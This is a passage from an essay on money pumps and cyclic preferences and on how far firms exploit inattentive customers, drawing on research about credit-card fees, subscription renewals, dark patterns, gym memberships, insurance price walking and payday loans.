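There are also people whom a trader can exploit although they seem perfectly sensible. Suppose a student is about to take a medicine that has a one-in-five chance of making her gloomy. If it does, she will put her chance of having passed an exam at 50 percent, although she thinks now that it would really be 75 percent. A trader makes her two offers today, both fair by her present beliefs:

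- for $1, a ticket worth $5 if she becomes gloomy;
- for $15, a ticket worth $20 if she passed, with a full refund if she does not become gloomy.

If the medicine doesn't change her mood, she gets the refund and loses $1. If it makes her gloomy, she gains $4 on the first ticket, then sells the second back for $10 because she now thinks it is worth only that. She loses $5 on the second ticket, so she again loses $1 overall. Skyrms showed that foresight doesn't protect her if the trader adds a few cents to each deal and will offer to buy tomorrow no matter what she does today.

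The numbers come from an example of Christensen's that Rabinowicz works through. Christensen thinks common sense often requires this sort of distrust of one's future opinions, for instance when drugs may affect them. In 2000, Rabinowicz had already compared such cases with cyclic preferences to question whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. The comparison seems a good reason for doubt, because if a sensible person can face a sure loss, the loss alone can't be what makes cyclic preferences irrational.

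A recent argument by Elga and Gustafsson leaves the question open. It concerns people who would rather bet on a fair coin than on a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever side or colour they have to back. Suppose such a person holds a ticket that pays $100 on heads and will be able to swap it for one that pays $100 on red. Before she decides, she will learn whether the results match, meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the tickets pay the same. If they don't, hers pays only on black and the other only on red, and she may well be indifferent between them. So whatever she learns, an extra cent will be enough to make her swap, although today she clearly prefers the heads ticket. Foreseeing this, she would pay a small sum now to rule out the swap, and so pay for a ticket she could have kept for free. If she would favour black over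 red after learning that the results didn't match, the same scheme works with tickets on tails and black.

Elga and Gustafsson conclude only that treating the coin and the urn differently is irrational if vulnerability to money pumps is irrational. Someone who finds the preference for the coin reasonable could instead conclude that the vulnerability is harmless.

### Offering everything at once

In a 2013 paper that Levy discusses, Gustafsson tried to do without the series of trades. He supposed that the man with cyclic preferences over three academic posts must pick one in a single choice. Nobody charges the man for anything, so he has no exploitation to foresee or avoid. But whichever post he picks, he prefers one of the others.

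Levy objects that a person's preferences between pairs of options need not determine his choice among three. He borrows John Broome's example of Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather stay at home than visit Rome. But Maurice would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could be in the mountains would seem cowardly. If he can choose among all three, he may happily go to Rome, which will seem cultured rather than cowardly.

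One might reply that Maurice's preferences aren't cyclic, because staying at home out of cowardice is a different option from staying at home when the alternative is Rome. Broome warned that if people could always redescribe their options like this, nobody could have cyclic preferences, and the rule against them would forbid nothing. Levy therefore also considers a person for whom the two versions of an option don't differ in any way that matters. He argues that even this person might choose A from the full set without regret, because preferring C to A when those are the only options doesn't commit him to preferring C to A when B is also available.

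Rabinowicz makes a related point against Levi, who thought cycles were irrational because they left a person with no acceptable choice from the whole set. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if the person can still find one option worth choosing when she considers them all together. A persistent trader can still pump her, because he only lets her choose between two outcomes at a time. If that is right, the single choice is not a purer form of the money pump, since a person with a benign cycle passes Gustafsson's 2013 test but still loses her $3.

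### Inconsistent people whom nobody can pump

Cubitt and Sugden's 2001 result, that inconsistent behaviour can be safe from money pumps, approaches the question from the other side.

Someone with cyclic preferences could protect herself with a simple rule, which is not theirs. She accepts a swap only if she prefers what she would get to everything she has held so far. Starting with A, she pays $1 for C. She then refuses B because she prefers A, which she held at the start. No trader can bring her back to something she used to own with less money than she had then, because she would prefer her earlier position. The rule also protects her from the 2020 pump, since she refuses to pay for A, refuses B and takes C.

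Her choices are still inconsistent by the usual standard. She refuses to trade C for B because she used to own A, whereas someone with the same preferences who had started with C would have accepted. Gustafsson excludes behaviour like this by assuming that only the options still open to a person affect what it is rational for her to choose. That assumption is natural if she is asking what would be best from now on, but less obvious if she wants a policy that will keep her from losing money.

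Safety from money pumps is a low standard, since a person who refused every offer would meet it. This is presumably why Cubitt and Sugden also formulate a requirement of "maximal opportunism". They find that inconsistent behaviour can satisfy both requirements. They can derive something close to the standard theory only by combining maximal opportunism with two further conditions. A person's choices then follow a single ranking, and her choice between two gambles doesn't depend on any outcomes that the gambles share. The case for consistency must therefore rest partly on those two conditions, and anyone who rejects them can reject the conclusion without becoming vulnerable to a money pump.

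Their result also suggests that economic selection would not necessarily leave only coherent agents. Even if traders drove out everyone they could pump, people with cyclic preferences would survive if they followed the rule above or never traded.

Evidence about how firms behave can't refute Gustafsson's claim that cyclic preferences are irrational. His argument requires only that a dean who keeps charging for new contracts is possible, and such a dean would be possible even if every bank stopped at $90 a year. Evidence that banks emptied their customers' accounts wouldn't support his claim either, because most of those customers would have overlooked a price, which is a different failing from having cyclic preferences.

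A proof that someone is irrational does not establish what will happen to her. The football fan can go on thinking that 40 and 40 make 70 for the rest of her life if nobody offers her the three tickets. Whether she loses money depends on who trades with her and what they gain by it. Predictions that artificial agents will become coherent must also rest on assumptions about the agents' circumstances.

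## Whether overcharged customers notice, learn or leave

In the retention model, restraint is profitable only if each additional dollar of charges drives away more customers than the last. A study that compares two levels of harshness can show that harsher treatment drives away more customers, but at least three levels are needed to show that the losses accelerate. Customers may also stay and learn to avoid a charge, or they may not notice it.

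### Pumping people in the laboratory

Many people put a higher price on one bet but, given the choice, would rather play another. Psychologists call this preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic, two psychologists who discovered it in the 1960s, recorded an interview with a student about these two bets:

- Bet A gives 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise loses 150.
- Bet B gives 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and otherwise loses 100.

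The bets are worth almost the same on average, about 385 points each. The student always chose B, but he priced A at 550 points and B at 400. Lichtenstein then walked him through a money pump. She sold him A for 550 points, gave him B in exchange for A, and bought B back for 401. He ended with no bet and 149 fewer points.

He told her he had noticed the loss "immediately", and asked how many times they were going to do this. But noticing the money pump did not make him consistent. To escape it while still choosing B, he would have had to price A at 399 points or less, and he said this would only make him look rational, because A was worth more than that to him. He also couldn't honestly say he would be happier playing A.

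Economists have since used such trades as an experimental treatment, as Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien did early on in *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985). In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), Chu and Chu put people through a losing cycle of trades each time their choices and prices conflicted. The subjects quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they stayed consistent with new pairs of bets.

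Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the lesson from being money-pumped also carried over to imaginary bets where the prize was an experience, such as seeing a grizzly bear, and nobody could lose money. Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *Rationality Crossovers*, produced the same effects just by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without pumping anyone.

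It is less clear what these people learned, though they may have discovered what they really preferred. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz give this view some support in *Preference Reversals*, which reanalyses earlier experiments. They found that when the payment rules reward truthful answers, stable preferences plus random error explain people's behaviour as well as any model could.

The subjects may instead have learned only that pricing a long shot high gets them into trouble. In the study by Cherry and his co-authors, the main change was that people lowered their prices for the riskier bets. Cherry and Shogren's subjects went on to price long shots lower even outside the tasks that produce reversals. That looks more like general caution about long shots than like people discovering what they prefer.

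Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, doubt that either kind of lesson is good evidence about real markets. A person who loses money within minutes of making a mistake can easily connect the two. Outside the laboratory, they argue, such obvious money pumps are usually found only in confidence tricks, and people protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by making their preferences consistent. In the paper's own repeated markets, where nobody pumped the traders, the usual gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals did not decline.

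One reason may be that only some mistakes lose money in a market. Suppose someone values a mug at $10 but carelessly bids $14 in an auction where the market sets the price. If the price is $12, she overpays by $2 and has a reason to bid less next time. If it is $9, she gets a bargain, and if it is $15, she buys nothing. Her mistake costs her nothing in either case, so she has no reason to correct it. In the laboratory pumps, by contrast, the experimenter arranged the trades so that every inconsistency cost money.

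People also repeat mistakes that cost them money. Bossaerts, Shachat and Xie (2018), in *Arbitrage Opportunities*, set up markets in an asset whose remaining payments always added up to a known sum. Anyone who sold it for 4 pesos when 9 pesos of payments remained was certain to lose 5. Traders repeatedly made deals like this. Raising the number of traders by 150 percent made the losses smaller but more frequent. Giving the original number of traders 150 percent more to trade with made the losses both smaller and less frequent.

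### Cardholders who learn and forget

Credit-card fees more closely resemble the charges that firms collect from real customers. *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2013) followed about 128,000 American accounts from 2002 to 2004. New cardholders paid about $14 a month in three kinds of fees, not counting interest. The table shows how often accounts of different ages incurred each fee in a given month.

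| | New account | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash advance | 42% | 27% | 8% |
| Late payment | 27% | 19% | 7% |
| Exceeding the credit limit | 11% | 5% | 1% |

In dollars, the fees fell by about 75 percent over the four years.

The improvement was uneven. A customer who had paid a late fee one month was 40 percent less likely than average to pay one the next, but Agarwal and his co-authors estimate that this effect fades by 10 to 20 percent a month. At 15 percent a month, a 40 percent reduction shrinks to 15 percent after six more months and to 6 percent after a year. They cite a study of video rentals that found a similar pattern, in which customers returned videos on time after a recent fine but the effect weakened over time.

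Higher-income cardholders learned about twice as fast as lower-income ones and forgot at half the rate or less. Fees like these therefore fall most heavily on people with less money, even if everyone starts out equally careless.

Agarwal and his co-authors could not observe what cardholders knew or were thinking about, and they describe their findings as suggestive correlations. But they found that people who had just paid a late fee were especially likely to make their next payment more than two weeks early, as one would expect if the fee had caught their attention.

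*How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) offers a different explanation for the decline. It covers about 243,000 British cards opened in 2013 and 2014, when customers could set up automatic payment for free. Late fees again fell sharply, but only because some customers switched to automatic payment after missing a due date. Those who kept paying by hand missed payments as often as before, about one month in five.

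An average can therefore fall even if nobody becomes more careful. If 100 people each miss a fifth of their payments and 50 of them set up automatic payment, the average falls to a tenth, even though the other 50 are no better at remembering. Gathergood and his co-authors originally concluded that consumers do not learn to avoid late fees, but dropped the claim after referees pointed out that setting up an automatic payment could count as learning. They also accept that the American customers may have had to rely on memory, because automatic payment was not yet widespread there.

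The people who kept paying by hand were not short of money. They had slightly less card debt than those who switched, though they tended to live in areas with lower incomes and less education. With a £12 late fee, a customer who misses one monthly payment in five pays about £29 a year, and the bank can collect this for as long as she relies on her memory. Late payment can also raise her interest rate, which adds to the cost.

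Even customers who switch to automatic payments may save less than they expect. If a customer sets the payment at the minimum and stops looking at her balance, she avoids the late fee but may pay more interest. The bank then recovers some of the lost fee revenue.

Neither study found that the fall in fees came from angry customers closing their accounts. Agarwal and his co-authors got much the same result using only accounts that stayed active for all three years. So a cardholder who notices a fee seems more likely to avoid the next one than to leave. The bank loses that fee income but can still earn interest from her, so it has less reason for restraint than the retention model suggests.

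These data also can't show whether a larger fee would have driven people away faster, because the American bank charged either $30 or $35 for paying late and every British bank in the study charged the legal maximum of £12.

### Readers who avoided a trap

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) reports a 2018 field experiment in which a large European newspaper offered trial subscriptions to about 1.4 million readers who had reached its paywall. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were free or cost €0.99. Some ended automatically, while others turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled by telephone, letter, email or a web form. The full price was €19.99 a month for the first two months and €34.99 after that.

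Automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who subscribed during the trial period by 35 percent, while charging €0.99 instead of nothing reduced it by only 9 percent. Miller and his co-authors estimate that automatic renewal put off as many readers as raising the trial price by about €4 would have.

Readers were right to be wary, because a typical reader who was slow to cancel had an 85 percent chance each month of failing to end a subscription she no longer wanted. At those odds, someone who wants to leave when the trial ends will pay about €175 on average before she manages it. More than half of the people who stayed subscribed through automatic renewal did not visit the website at all in the two weeks after their trial. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, found the same inertia in payment-card data. Cancellations of ten subscription services jumped when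 customers had their cards replaced and had to decide whether to renew.

The newspaper experiment provides new evidence that most readers prone to inertia knew they were. In the main estimate, 46 percent of readers were prone to inertia, but only 8 percent of those failed to foresee it. The rest accepted automatic renewal only if the trial seemed worth the risk of paying for longer than they wanted. Miller and his co-authors also describe a 2025 field experiment by Rodemeier in which shoppers knew they might never claim a rebate.

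Few readers were naive, but they were up to five times as common among those who accepted automatic renewal as among readers in general. So a firm can still attract enough naive customers with a contract that most people see through.

For several months after the trials, readers who had seen the newspaper's automatic-renewal offer spent 20 to 38 percent more days subscribed than the others, because people on these contracts were slow to cancel. The difference then shrank and reversed after about a year. Over the whole period, including 20 months after the trials, automatic renewal reduced the number of people who ever subscribed by 23 percent. The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, because in a 2023 draft Miller and colleagues estimated a fall of only 10 percent over two years.

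Some readers seem to have held the automatic-renewal offer against the newspaper. All readers could buy the same contracts after the trial period, but those who had seen the offer were 7 percent less likely to subscribe in the following 20 months. The €0.99 charge had no such lasting effect. Miller and his co-authors call the reaction to automatic renewal "spite", but in their model it amounts to only about 3 cents a month, which seems very little compared with a subscription price of €34.99.

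Losing subscribers did not clearly cost the newspaper money. Automatic renewal brought in about 2.5 cents more per reader who saw the offer, compared with average revenue of roughly 29 cents, although the difference was no longer statistically significant by the sixteenth month. Miller and his co-authors suggest that firms might eventually bring in more revenue by making it easy to cancel. That may prove true, since automatic renewal left the newspaper with fewer subscribers, but it had not happened after 20 months.

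A newspaper without a comparison group could easily miss the lost readers. Among people who had accepted a trial, it would find that they were 13 times as likely to become paying subscribers with automatic renewal as without it. People who saw the offer and stayed away would not appear in its customer records. Firms can't respond to losses they can't measure, so some may treat customers more harshly than is profitable without realising it.

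The experiment shows that customers avoid a contract designed to exploit them, and that some stay away long afterwards. But it compared only two renewal policies and kept the later price the same for everyone, so it can't show whether customers leave at an accelerating rate as a firm takes more from them.

### When pressure drives people away

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, ran an experiment comparing three levels of pressure in manipulative web design. They surveyed a representative sample of American adults about privacy. After about ten minutes, they told each participant that they had signed her up for identity-theft protection, which would be free for six months and then cost a monthly fee.

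One group could simply accept or decline. A second group faced mild pressure. Their first screen offered a preselected button marked as recommended and another marked "Other options", and people who declined had to click through further screens and give a reason. The third group faced the same screens, but might also have to sit through three pages about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown, and answer a confusing question in which "No, cancel" meant accepting the plan.

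| | Plain choice | Mild pressure | Aggressive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Expressed anger in a comment | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Quit the survey under pressure | (not possible) | 1.5% | 11.1% |

Mild pressure more than doubled acceptance and produced almost no extra anger. Aggressive pressure added a similar number of acceptances, but the share of people who expressed anger doubled and many more quit, even though quitting meant losing their payment for the survey. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that departures rise faster as treatment gets harsher.

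Participants' interest in taking another survey does not fit this pattern. Luguri and Strahilevitz asked them to rate it from 1 to 7. The average was 4.46 with a plain choice, 4.11 under mild pressure and 3.97 under aggressive pressure, and the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. By this measure, most of the damage came from the mild design, and a firm that watched only for complaints would not have noticed it.

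The extra anger also came entirely from people who refused the plan. People who accepted under aggressive pressure were in no worse a mood than those who accepted a plain offer. A firm using these methods would therefore mostly annoy people who weren't going to pay it anyway.

Whether the aggressive design is worth using depends on what the people it drives away might have bought later. Per 1,000 people, it produces about 118 more acceptances than the mild one and drives away about 97 more people. If the anger of those who stay costs the firm nothing, the aggressive design is more profitable as long as losing a customer costs less than about 1.2 times the value of an acceptance. That loss is zero for a seller that expected no other business from the customer, but it could be large for a bank that might have sold her a mortgage.

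People reacted to the pressure but not detectably to the price. Luguri and Strahilevitz told some people that the plan would cost $2.99 a month after the free period and others that it would cost $8.99, and acceptance did not differ significantly. In a later presentation of *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Strahilevitz describes a second experiment with 3,777 people and a wider price gap. About 20 percent accepted at $8.99 a month and 17 percent at $38.99, again not a significant difference. The evidence of acceleration therefore concerns how hard a firm pushes its customers, not how much it takes from them.

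Some people in the second experiment did not know they had accepted the plan. When the researchers asked whether they would "prefer not to decline" it, a third said yes, which meant accepting it, but only half of those said afterwards that they had accepted. Real customers in this position would have no reason to complain or leave until a bill arrived, and perhaps not even then if they didn't read it.

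The plan in these experiments did not exist, and the researchers explained the deception at the end, so nobody was billed or had a subscription to cancel. In the second experiment, 74 percent said they would be at least somewhat likely to cancel after a free month. Strahilevitz thinks this probably greatly overstates how many would cancel, and he seems to be right, since the newspaper readers kept paying for subscriptions they no longer wanted.

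## Markets where customers overpay for years and stay

Like newspaper readers, some customers in other markets keep paying for things they don't use. Researchers and regulators have measured similar losses at gyms, subscription services and insurers, where a typical customer loses a few hundred dollars a year or less. The reasons she doesn't lose more vary by market, and only sometimes include the firm's wish to keep her.

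### Gym members who stay away

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs between 1997 and 2001. Two of the clubs charged $70 to $85 a month for a membership that renewed automatically until the member cancelled in person or in writing. Anyone could instead buy ten visits for $100.

Gym members who paid the full monthly fee, without an employer subsidy, went about 4.4 times a month in their first six months, so each visit cost them around $17. Four out of five would have saved money by paying per visit. Over a whole membership they paid $1,423 on average, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with ten-visit passes. At about $81 a month, $1,423 covers roughly a year and a half, so they overpaid by some $420 a year.

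Part of this money went on months in which members didn't go at all. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of her contract, at a cost of $187, and a fifth of members let at least four months pass. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long a member with accurate expectations would wait to cancel. Once she stops going, a $70 monthly fee costs her $2.33 a day. If cancelling takes no more than $10 worth of her time on at least one day in five, she should cancel within about four days on average. A present-biased member who knows about her bias should take less than a week. But in their model, a naive member with a β of 0.7 who seldom goes delays for about two months, close to what they observed.

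Some members may have overpaid knowingly. They might dislike paying at the door, or hope that a membership will motivate them to exercise. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 people in a shopping mall to imagine going five times a month, when passes would cost $50 and a membership $70. Eighteen still chose the membership, which suggests that a fair number of people would knowingly pay a $20 premium.

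But gym-goers in the same survey expected to make 9.5 visits in the following month, while members of the three clubs averaged 4.2. Someone who went 9.5 times a month would be right to buy the membership. The comparison is rough because the survey was small and its respondents were not members of those clubs. A preference for flat fees also doesn't explain why people keep paying for two months after they stop going.

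The clubs also sold annual contracts, and the results suggest that requiring customers to renew limits their losses. An annual member paid ten monthly fees in advance for twelve months, after which the contract ended unless she signed up again. In the first year, annual members also overpaid, at about $15 a visit. Most then let the contract lapse, and those who stayed for a second year went about six times a month. Over their whole memberships, annual members lost nothing on average compared with buying passes.

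An end date on a membership protected members better than competition did. Of the 97 clubs in the Boston area, 82 let people pay per visit, and the clubs in the study sold the cheaper passes at their front desks. Monthly members still overpaid because they thought they had already chosen the cheaper option.

The most a monthly member could lose was the fee, since she had seen it and agreed to it. To get more from absent members, a club would have had to raise the fee for regular ones as well, or find a way to tell the two groups apart when they joined. Much of the limit on her loss comes from the participation constraint, which keeps the monthly fee below what she thinks her visits will be worth, even if she overestimates how many she will make.

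### Subscriptions that people forget

A streaming subscription costs less than a gym membership, and people can forget it for longer. Einav and colleagues studied ten large American subscription services. They used the jump in cancellations when customers' payment cards were replaced to estimate how long people would keep subscribing if they reconsidered every month. In the two months around a replacement, services lost about 8 percent of their original subscribers a month, compared with 2 percent at other times.

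In the main model, subscribers reconsider their subscription in only 18 percent of months on average. The table shows the effect on subscribers who would cancel at some point if they were paying attention. The last column covers all subscribers, including those who would never cancel.

| | Months they stay | Months they would stay if attentive | Extra revenue from inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service G | 24 | 20 | 14% |
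| Service I | 55 | 4 | 116% |
| Service B | 14 | 4 | 230% |
| Average of all ten | 34 | 13 | 87% |

The average inattentive subscriber makes about 21 extra monthly payments. Einav and colleagues could not name the services and give no dollar figure for the loss. At $12 a month, the extra payments would total about $250, or just under $90 for each year of the subscription. The subscriber's actual loss would probably be smaller, because a service she wouldn't choose again may still be worth something to her. If it is worth $8 a month to her, she loses $4 a month rather than $12.

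These estimates also assume that automatic renewal doesn't affect who signs up. If it puts people off joining, as it did in the newspaper experiment, a firm that relied on inattention might earn less than the table implies.

The low monthly price seems to be the main limit on customers' losses. During the study, three of the services raised a monthly price by $1 or $2, and Einav and colleagues found a negligible effect on cancellations. This is some evidence for the flat part of the retention curve, where a slightly higher charge drives almost nobody away. No service tried a large increase, so the study provides no evidence about the steep part. Unless a service charges existing subscribers more than new ones, a large increase would also deter people who are deciding whether to join, since they do look at the price.

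Subscribers may also keep paying because they find it too much trouble to cancel, not because they have forgotten the subscription. Einav and colleagues fitted a second model on this assumption. It explained the data almost as well and raised the estimate of extra revenue to 120 percent. They think inattention is probably more important, partly because of a survey in which nearly 90 percent of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions. The average respondent was spending more than three times her first guess.

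Automatic renewal is also convenient for people who want to keep a service, and Einav and colleagues doubt that everyone should have to choose again each month. In his *Discussion* of their paper, Strulov-Shlain, one of the researchers who ran the newspaper experiment, accepts that much of the revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but says it is unclear how bad this is because that depends on why they don't cancel.

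People who had used their card for a cash advance, an expensive way to borrow, were less attentive than other subscribers. On average, the ratio of actual revenue to the revenue that full attention would produce was 75 percent larger for them. Convenience does not easily explain this difference, because there is no obvious reason for them to value it so much more than everyone else. A general tendency to overlook charges would explain both the cash advances and the inattention to subscriptions.

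American law has mostly tried to make cancelling easier. A 2010 federal law requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a broader "click-to-cancel" rule, but an appeals court struck it down in July 2025, before its main provisions took effect. Easier cancellation does little for customers who have forgotten they are paying. According to Einav and colleagues' model, a rule that ended subscriptions every six months unless the customer renewed them would remove about 45 percent of the extra revenue sellers earn from customers' inattention.

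### Insurance that costs more every year

Gyms and subscription services mostly charge their forgetful customers the same price as everyone else. British insurers went further and based each customer's price partly on how likely she was to leave. In *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), an interim report on home and motor insurance, Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reported that insurers often sold the first year at a discount and raised the premium at each renewal, with the largest increases for people who seemed unlikely to switch. Only one firm in the FCA's sample earned the same margin on all its business.

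This practice, called price walking, is the closest match to the retention model in these markets. The firm estimates how a customer's chance of staying falls as the price rises, then sets her price accordingly. *Transactional fairness and pricing practices in consumer markets* (Lyons and Sugden, 2021) describes a common strategy of tailoring each increase so that it is not obviously excessive. An insurer that does this limits its increases only because a larger one might make the customer notice that she is overpaying.

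The FCA found that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion, or £200 each, by paying the average price for their risk. Some had been with their insurer for less than four years, but between 2019 and 2021, 22 percent of home policies were at least seven years old and 10 percent were more than ten years old, according to Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. A customer who overpaid by £200 a year for ten years would lose £2,000.

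People who shopped around could get a good deal, but those who didn't were often less able to afford the higher prices. One in three of the people who paid high prices showed some sign of vulnerability, such as having little money to fall back on. On combined buildings and contents policies, customers with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than richer ones.

Competition limited insurers' profits but not the prices these customers paid. The FCA put the cost of attracting new business at £2.3 billion a year, or about £50 for every policy sold. The consultancy Oxera notes in its commentary *GI pricing practices market study* that there was no evidence of excessive profits. So insurers seem to have spent much of the money they took from loyal customers on winning new ones, as the model of hidden prices predicts. Some of it went to discounts for people who switched every year, and some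 to the effort of attracting them.

Many customers knew roughly how this worked. In a survey for the FCA, cited by Lyons and Sugden (2023) in *Transactional fairness in consumer markets*, 89 percent agreed that first-time customers typically pay less. A busy person with a good salary may reasonably decide that a cheaper policy isn't worth an evening of filling in forms. Lyons and Sugden allow for such cases, in which the people who overpay are short of time rather than money.

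But a customer can know that new customers pay less without knowing how much less. If an insurer raises her premium each year by £15 more than its costs rise, no single increase is worth an evening spent comparing insurers, but by the tenth renewal she is overpaying by £150 a year and has lost £825. The FCA also found that people who paid high premiums were less likely to understand how renewing affected their price. The explanation that customers stay for convenience therefore looks weakest for the people who lost the most.

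In January 2022 the FCA banned price walking in home and motor insurance. An insurer may no longer quote a renewing customer more than it would charge an equivalent new one. It must also let people stop automatic renewal through every channel they can use to buy a policy. Chan and colleagues, economists at the FCA, compared average prices before and after the ban.

| | New customers paid | Existing customers paid |
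|---|---|---|
| Home, 2019–2021 | £177 | £272 |
| Home, 2022–early 2024 | £222 | £272 |
| Motor, 2019–2021 | £458 | £437 |
| Motor, 2022–early 2024 | £569 | £460 |

The gap between what existing and new home insurance customers paid fell from £95 to £49. Nearly all of the fall came from higher prices for new customers, although existing customers also gained in a sense because their premiums stayed level while other prices rose fast. These averages don't adjust for risk, so part of either gap may reflect differences in what people were insuring.

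Risk matters even more in motor insurance, where existing customers already paid slightly less than new ones before the ban. They were much safer drivers on average and should have paid even less, so insurers had been earning higher margins on them. After the ban, the price difference grew from £21 to £109.

Chan and colleagues separated the effect of the ban from inflation by comparing groups of policies that had been more and less exposed to price walking. They estimate that the ban lowered the average motor premium by £6.63 (plausible range £0.68 to £12.59), and they found no significant effect on home premiums. The FCA had expected the ban to save customers £4.2 billion over ten years. The central estimate is now £1.6 billion, all of it in motor insurance.

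A saving of £6.63 is about 1.5 percent of a typical motor premium before the ban. The ban seems to have moved a good deal of money from customers who switch to customers who stay, while taking much less from insurers. This is what we would expect if competition had already forced insurers to spend most of the overcharge on discounts for new customers.

Margins still rise a little the longer a customer stays. When the FCA investigated individual firms, it mostly accepted their explanations or found technical errors. One legitimate reason for the rise is that people who care least about price are the least likely to leave, so they make up a larger share of long-standing customers. An insurer may still earn more from them if it would charge an equivalent new customer the same price.

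Insurers may also have found other ways to earn the money. The consumer group Fairer Finance argues that the ban sped up the "hollowing out" of policies, citing research that found the number of basic "essentials" policies had tripled. Chan and colleagues did not find that core policies had lost features, but their results on quality were mixed and they draw no firm conclusion.

The ban also does not cover some charges. Before the ban, the FCA had found that insurers made profits mainly from sources other than underwriting, including add-ons and the interest on premiums paid monthly. It later studied that interest and considered a cap on rates, but the trade publication GRIP reports that the FCA's final report ruled out any market-wide intervention for now.

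### Card issuers and customers who might default

Credit cards provide the closest test of deliberate restraint. A gym loses future fees if a member goes bankrupt, but a bank may also lose the money it has lent, so it has a stronger reason not to drive its cardholders into bankruptcy.

In *The Failure of Competition in the Credit Card Market* (1991), the economist Lawrence Ausubel reported that major card issuers earned three to five times the ordinary return in banking between 1983 and 1988. One would expect competition to prevent such profits, because about 4,000 American firms issued cards and no regulation kept others out. But card interest rates hardly moved when banks' borrowing costs fell.

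The trouble of changing cards could explain some of this, but Ausubel doubted that it was enough to sustain such profits for so long. He thought many people chose a card without expecting to borrow on it and then borrowed anyway. Because they paid little attention to the interest rate, a bank that lowered its rate would mostly attract people who already planned to borrow heavily, and these were more likely to default. Banks therefore had little to gain by undercutting one another.

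High profits give a bank something to protect, as in Klein and Leffler's model. They are not enough to show restraint, because a firm taking all it could would also have them.

Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar looked more directly at how issuers treat different customers, using credit card offers mailed to Americans. According to Laibson's summary of the 2018 version of their study, issuers sent less educated people offers with lower introductory interest rates but much higher fees for paying late or exceeding the credit limit. Such offers are back-loaded, meaning that they look cheap when the customer signs and become expensive later. Issuers that simply wanted to take as much as possible from anyone likely to misjudge an offer would have had no reason to hold back when those people were short of money.

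Credit card issuers relied less on back-loaded and hidden fees when customers were more exposed to a sudden loss of income. Ru and Schoar found this by studying increases in state unemployment insurance, which make it easier for people to keep up their payments after losing a job. Issuers relied more on these fees when customers had this protection.

Suppose a customer owes a bank $3,000 and will pay $400 this year in charges she didn't expect. If she defaults, the bank loses the $3,000 and collects none of the charges, so it might limit what it takes from her to keep her solvent.

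| Chance of default | Expected charges | Expected loss on the loan | Bank's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $380 | $150 | $230 |
| 10% | $360 | $300 | $60 |
| 15% | $340 | $450 | −$110 |

The same hidden charges are profitable only if the customer's income is secure. The charges can also cause her to default. When her risk of default is 5 percent, the bank gains from charging another $100 only if this raises the risk by less than about 2.7 percentage points. A customer close to default is therefore a poor target for such charges, even if she would never notice them.

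Unlike the firm in the retention model, a bank that fears default has a reason to limit what it charges even a customer who never notices she is overpaying. But that reason applies only while the bank's own money is at risk. Payday lenders can often collect before the borrower pays her other bills, so they have less reason to fear default.

Issuers may also show less restraint than Ru and Schoar's result first suggests. An issuer could take just as much from a risky customer by charging her a high interest rate from the start, or it could refuse to lend to her. The evidence covers the terms of the offers, not what people ended up paying. More generous unemployment benefits might also lead issuers to compete harder by offering low introductory rates, and they would then have to recover the lost revenue through later fees. It seems safe to conclude that issuers adjust their hidden charges to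 the customer's ability to keep paying, but not that poorer customers lose less overall.

Some cardholders presumably pay for convenience. Borrowing $500 for a month at 20 percent a year costs about $8, a reasonable price for a loan that needs no application. But convenience can't easily explain the pattern in the offers. A customer who knew she would pay late would look for a card with a low late fee, so issuers would gain nothing by moving the cost from the introductory rate to the fee.

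The law limits these charges more directly than it limits gym fees or subscriptions. Under the 2009 American law, penalty fees must be reasonable and proportional to the lapse, a bank needs the customer's consent before charging her for exceeding her credit limit, and it usually can't raise the interest rate on money she has already borrowed. All three rules cover back-end terms, which customers are least likely to check.

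In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to cut most late fees at large credit card issuers to $8, but a court threw out the rule in April 2025. Banks could therefore still charge about $30 for a first late payment. A customer who pays late three times a year would lose around $90, and neither her bank nor its rivals would have much reason to help her pay on time.

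## Markets and frauds that do ruin their victims

A gym member who stops exercising loses a few hundred dollars a year, which is unlikely to bankrupt her. Payday borrowers, heavy gamblers and victims of investment fraud can end up much worse off. In the retention model, a firm is more likely to take all of a customer's money if she has large savings, will probably leave soon anyway, or could lose the same money to rivals. Investment fraud fits these conditions closely. Payday lending mostly doesn't, yet it probably pushes some borrowers into bankruptcy.

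### Payday loans that last for months

A payday loan is a small loan that is due on the borrower's next payday. Lenders typically charge $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks. A borrower who can't spare the full amount on payday can often pay the fee and extend the loan, or repay it and borrow again within days.
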